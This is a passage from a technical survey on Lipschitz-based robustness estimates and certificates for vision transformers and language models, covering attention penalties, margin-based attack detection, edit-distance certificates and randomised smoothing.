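| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 93.0 → 96.5 | 31.9 → 52.9 | 9.1 → 10.4 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 → 85.7 | 14.1 → 27.5 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
| Ordinary, Imagenette | 98.4 → 99.8 | 52.6 → 58.4 | 11.6 → 20.0 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 82.7 → 87.2 | 52.7 → 52.6 | 48.3 → 48.8 |
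| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 61.2 → 54.9 | 30.2 → 27.7 | 26.1 → 22.8 |
| Adversarial, Imagenette | 91.4 → 89.8 | 67.4 → 64.8 | 64.4 → 62.0 |

With ordinary training, the penalty brings large gains under PGD, but clean accuracy also rises, so some of the improvement may come from a better classifier overall. On CIFAR-100, 7.6% of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly under AutoAttack without the penalty, and 7.7% with it. With adversarial training, the penalty makes ViT-B worse on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette under every attack. The penalty does help some smaller models. For example, DeiT-Ti's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rises from 38.7% to 51.1%.

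Adversarial training has a much larger effect than the penalty. Without the penalty, the adversarially trained ViT-B keeps 52.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255. The penalised model with ordinary training keeps about the same accuracy against a weaker attack, with two steps and changes of up to 2/255.

Hu and colleagues also tested transformers with redesigned attention. L2 attention has a global Lipschitz constant, unlike ordinary attention, but the L2 version of ViT-B had only 18.8% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, compared with 31.9% for the unmodified model. LipsFormer had 13.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the constraints are too strict for the models to learn well. The pretrained starting weights may also suit ordinary attention better.

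Some of the smaller differences in the study are unreliable. For Swin-Ti on CIFAR, the comparison methods' PGD accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, as they would be if they came from a single batch of 128 images. The standard error would then be about 4 percentage points, far more than the 0.3 points that separate SpecFormer from the unmodified model on CIFAR-10.

### A penalty on the attention pattern

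*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* proposes a different penalty, JaSMin, based on its formula for the softmax norm, $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a token's two largest attention weights. One version penalises the logarithm of this value, which pushes attention towards being either nearly uniform or concentrated on one token. The other version, with $k=10$, penalises the ratio of this value to the value of the same formula for the tenth- and eleventh-largest weights, which favours attention spread evenly over at least ten tokens. Either version can use the average or the maximum over tokens.

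The experiments start from a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet and train it for 40 epochs on CIFAR, without adversarial training. PGD takes four steps and AutoAttack ten. For CIFAR-100 and changes of up to 2/255, the accuracies in percent are:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.9 | 46.4 | 26.9 | 2.1 |
| SpecFormer, all three matrices | 90.0 | 44.1 | 27.6 | 3.0 |
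| SpecFormer, value matrix only | 91.0 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 2.1 |
| JaSMin, average | 89.0 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| JaSMin with $k=10$, maximum | 90.9 | 48.7 | 30.0 | 2.5 |

The paper also used power iteration to measure the Jacobian norm of the network after the patch embedding at every evaluation image. JaSMin lowered these norms considerably, while SpecFormer hardly changed their average. The model with lower measured norms did better under PGD, as the theory suggests. SpecFormer's small effect here contrasts with the large gains that Hu and colleagues reported. Their baseline had a clean accuracy of only 78.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.9% here, so it had more room to improve.

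AutoAttack reduces every model's accuracy to below 5%. The baseline classifies about a quarter of all test images correctly under four steps of PGD but not under AutoAttack with the same perturbation size, so PGD stopped well short of the worst case. JaSMin's advantage over the baseline shrinks from 6.5 percentage points under PGD to 2.1 under AutoAttack. Gradient masking may be one reason, because gradients through the attention weights are small when attention is concentrated on one token.

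The results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent, and the ranking of the models depends on the attack. The JaSMin setting in the fourth row of the table does slightly worse than the baseline, with 45.0% accuracy against 45.5% under PGD. Another setting, which penalises the maximum, lowers accuracy under FGSM from 74.7% to 65.6%, the lowest of any model, but has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 4.4%.

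### What the correlation can show

In these experiments, some penalties that lower the measured norm also make certain attacks less successful. The experiments do not show that the lower norm is the cause, because a penalty also changes the margins, the attention patterns and the gradients that an attack follows. The comparison covers a few variants of one architecture. It does not include adversarial training, so it cannot show whether JaSMin adds anything to that stronger defence.

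*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) avoids one weakness by using certified upper bounds instead of estimates. It compares a conventionally trained network with one trained to be robust, computing the bound and the attack failure rate on regions of the same size, and finds that the two measures agree. However, the robust training penalised the network's derivatives, which the Lipschitz bound also limits, so agreement on these two networks is weak evidence of how well the bound would rank models trained in other ways.

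### Why a lower constant can belong to a weaker model

The most obvious missing factor is the margin, which is the top class's lead over the runner-up. Suppose this lead changes by at most 10 per unit of distance in one model and by at most 2 in another. If their margins at an image are 5 and 0.5, the first model's prediction is guaranteed to hold up to distance 0.5 and the second's only up to 0.25, even though the second model has the lower constant.

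Changing the scale of the scores can also make the comparison meaningless. If we divide all the scores by 10, the constant and the margins both fall by a factor of 10, but every prediction stays the same and every adversarial example still works. A training method that only shrinks the last layer would appear to make the model less sensitive. Dividing the margin over each rival class by the norm of that margin's gradient removes this effect. The result is a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, and computing it takes one backward pass per rival class.

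Moving in the direction that changes the scores fastest may also have little effect on the prediction. In the earlier example of a last layer with rows $(10,0)$ and $(10,1)$, moving along the first coordinate changes both scores by the same large amount, so their difference stays the same.

In the WARP experiments of Hsu and colleagues, certified radii only weakly predicted accuracy on actual attacks. After repair, the median radius on the textual entailment dataset RTE was 0.305 for DistilBERT and 0.028 for BERT, but BERT classified more of the unseen adversarial texts correctly (47.9% against 44.1%). On the film-review dataset SST-2, DistilBERT's median radius was 13 times BERT's, but its accuracy on unseen attacks was only 4.3 percentage points higher (69.0% against 64.7%). The radii apply only to a late hidden layer.

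### A small gradient with a steep slope nearby

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* of a small transformer trained to find a marked token. Removing either of its two heads leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so the heads seem equally important. But the gradient of the loss on clean inputs has norm 0.0000027 for one head and 0.131 for the other. Someone using these norms to remove the less important head would choose the first.

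When an attack changed every input number by up to 0.05, the attention of the head with the tiny gradient switched to a different token in 18.3% of positions, compared with 5.0% for the other head. Under an attack of size 0.02, removing the head with the tiny gradient lowered accuracy to 90%, while removing the other kept it at 100%. The researchers also trained 20 versions from different random starts. At size 0.05, the gradient and their bounds over a neighbourhood disagreed about which head to remove in eight versions, and following the gradient was worse every time. The model's tokens have only eight numbers each, and the accuracies differ in steps of 10 percentage points, so some of the gaps may come from a single input.

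As with the masked gradients that mislead CLEVER, the derivative at the input is correct but does not describe the surroundings.

### Using the margin and the constant together

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the margin to detect attacks. If an attack of size at most $\epsilon$ changes the predicted class, the new class was not ahead of the original one before the attack. The attack can increase its lead over the original class by at most $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$, so the margin of the attacked input cannot exceed that amount. With $L=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ catches every successful attack of size at most $\epsilon$.

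It also rejects clean inputs with small margins, and a loose bound on $L$ would make it reject nearly everything. For ordinary pretrained models, the method therefore replaces $L$ with a local estimate. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with $\epsilon=0.1$, it detected all the attacks in the experiment and rejected 3.6% of clean images. A competing detector detected 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of clean images.

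If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. In the example, an estimate of 5 instead of 10 would halve the threshold to 0.71 and let through an attack with margin 1. The researchers therefore separately count the attacks for which the estimate was high enough. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every attack tested, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections also met the condition for a certificate. At $\epsilon=0.5$, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images, compared with 32.2% when the classifier was adversarially trained.

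### Token changes are large steps

An attacker can change an image's pixels very slightly, but someone typing text into a language model can only change whole tokens. Each token has a fixed embedding, so even the smallest edit moves the input a substantial distance.

Zhang and colleagues measured these distances in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* for BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. In the maximum norm, the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Their certificates cover changes of 0.001 to 0.002. Even the smallest distance is therefore 15 to 30 times too large for the certificates to cover, and the median is 53 to 106 times too large.

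The results look strong within that radius. At 0.002, the method certified BERT-tiny's prediction for 95 of 100 texts and GPT-2's next token for 20 of 50. However, the results for whole models depend on a sampled estimate of the linearisation error, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. This is not a proven bound, although the researchers found no counterexamples in 450 tests. Their results for attention in the first layer do not have this problem.

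Euclidean distances lead to the same conclusion. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) reports an average distance of 3.2 between token embeddings. A classifier on these embeddings with a margin of 10 would need a Lipschitz constant below $10/(\sqrt2\times3.2)=2.2$ to certify a token swap of average length. Even if every attention and feed-forward layer in a 12-block network had a constant of only 0.1, the product rule from earlier would give a constant of 9.8 for the whole network and a certified radius of 0.72. With layer constants of 1, the radius would be about $4\times10^{-7}$.

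Some methods do reach larger radii. The watermark paper certifies a detector that checks whether a text came from a particular model, and about 80% of the certified radii exceed 20. The paper estimates that a radius of 20 covers the random replacement of about 44 tokens. Changes to different tokens are perpendicular in the full input space, so $k$ swaps of length 3.2 have a combined length of $3.2\sqrt k$, and a radius of 20 covers about 39 of them. An attacker who chooses replacements farther from the original tokens could exceed the radius with fewer swaps.

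*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a small non-transformer classifier. Its certified radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. According to the paper, this comparison gives only an order of magnitude, because the certificate allows every position to change at once, while replacing a word changes only one.

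For a single swap, testing every possible replacement is often simpler than using a certificate. A 20-token sentence has 610,420 possible one-token replacements with BERT-tiny's vocabulary, and a computer can run this small model on all of them. For two swaps, the number rises to about 180 billion.

### Certificates that count edits

A Lipschitz constant can also be defined with a distance made for text, such as the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound this constant for convolutional text classifiers. Luo and colleagues explain that the method divides each layer's output by the layer's constant during training, so that the difference between any two class scores changes by at most 1 per edit.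 A prediction with a margin of 2.5 is therefore certified against any two edits.

On AG News, the method verifies 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. It is about 10,000 times faster than earlier verification methods, but it does not cover transformers. Brau and colleagues call it a first step towards Lipschitz certificates for language.

Randomised smoothing also works for transformers, and its guarantees can be stated as a number of edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random from many copies of a text, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion. If an attacker substitutes $r$ tokens, all of them are deleted in a share $0.9^r$ of the copies, and the attack has no effect on those copies. The probability of any class can therefore change by at most $1-0.9^r$. If the top two classes have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, five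 substitutions can shrink the gap of 0.90 by at most $2(1-0.9^5) \approx 0.82$, so the prediction is safe. Six could shrink it by 0.94, so the guarantee stops at five.

*CERT-ED* proves that substitutions are the worst kind of edit for its certificate, so the same radius covers any mixture of edits. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives separate certificates for attackers limited to one kind of edit. In the example, an attacker who can only insert tokens would need at least seven insertions. But the classifier receives only about two words of a 20-word sentence, and many texts are impossible to classify from so little.

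*SAFER* (2020) covers only attacks that replace words with synonyms. Its defense makes many copies of the input, randomly replacing each word with one from a set of similar words, and takes a vote over the model's predictions. If the 100-word sets for a word and its synonym share 90 words, replacing the word with that synonym changes the probability of any class by at most 0.1.

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) verified 200 test examples per task for ordinary BERT models. On SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, 6.42% of examples resisted every permitted substitution of four words. On IMDB, a dataset of much longer film reviews, 61.52% resisted every permitted substitution of three words.

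The text itself also limits the robustness radius, and a better proof cannot remove that limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if changing two tokens removes the unsafe meaning of a request, a correct detector should change its answer, so its robustness radius is at most one token. A small radius may therefore reflect the meaning of the text rather than a weakness in the model.

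### Small embedding changes in large language models

Continuous changes to the input matter when an attacker has the model's weights and can feed it arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings. They also help researchers study how a model responds to perturbations.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured the attention layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It used 50 rounds of power iteration with both JVPs and VJPs, and took the square root correctly. The norm was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

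They attribute all amplification beyond the weight norms to changes in the attention weights, arguing that a weighted average cannot enlarge a change. That holds for the largest change in any single token, but the Frobenius norm they measure can grow by a factor of $\sqrt n$ even when the attention weights are fixed, as in the earlier example where every token attends to the first one. The observed growth could therefore come partly from tokens that receive attention from throughout the text.

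They also moved the embedding of one token slightly and followed the change through the network. It grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, doubling the initial change doubled the result. When the model wrote text, two nearly identical starting inputs typically gave the same tokens for a while, until one token differed, after which the texts diverged. The model always picked the most likely token, so the difference did not come from random sampling.

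At still smaller scales, rounding error dominates. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that a language model's sensitivity to such perturbations depended on their size but not their direction, even for directions whose singular values differed by five orders of magnitude. Power iteration describes the model's smooth mathematical function, which excludes rounding, so it cannot predict these effects.

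These measurements do not show how often attacks succeed. A different word may leave the answer's meaning unchanged. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, can differ from an ordinary request in hundreds of tokens, and the local constant at the ordinary request does not describe the model's behavior that far away.

### Where the estimates are useful

The estimates are well suited to comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Each comparison should use the same inputs and settings, and include the margin divided by the gradient norm as well as the constant. A sudden change between checkpoints is a good reason to run stronger attacks on the newer one.

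The estimates can also locate sensitive layers, but the measurement needs to include normalisation. Suppose a feed-forward layer has a local constant of 20, and the tokens entering the RMSNorm before it have a root-mean-square size of 40. Normalisation divides small changes by about 40, so the combined constant is at most about 0.5. Ranking layers without normalisation could put this one near the top even though it adds little to a disturbance.

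*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses a VJP to find the important tokens in a text. It chooses a direction $v$ in the final hidden state, such as one that favours a particular next word, and computes $\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert$ for every input token $t$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian with respect to that token. One backward pass gives all the values. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to all the embeddings and records how much the probability of each generated token varies. Tokens with high variation mark places where the model could easily have continued differently. Both methods help choose which tokens to examine, and tests with real token changes can then check the result.

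A lower bound can also refute a claimed upper bound. Rounding error aside, one pair of inputs or one JVP inside the region is enough if its ratio of output change to input change exceeds the claimed constant. Failing to find such a case does not prove the bound. Nair measured softmax on the attention scores of vision transformers and found that the largest ratio over all heads, layers, tokens and images stayed below ½, but only the proof guarantees that bound for every input.

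*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) claims a bound that fails such a test. It bounds the global constant of a language model by the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms and its activations' constants, and claims that residual connections do not increase this bound. But a residual block with the identity as its only layer computes $x+x$, which doubles every change even though the product of norms is 1. Attention can exceed the bound by much more. In the earlier example with the tokens 0, 10 and −10, all the weights are 1, so the claimed bound is again 1, but a JVP in the direction of the first token shows that token's output changing 67 times as fast as its input.
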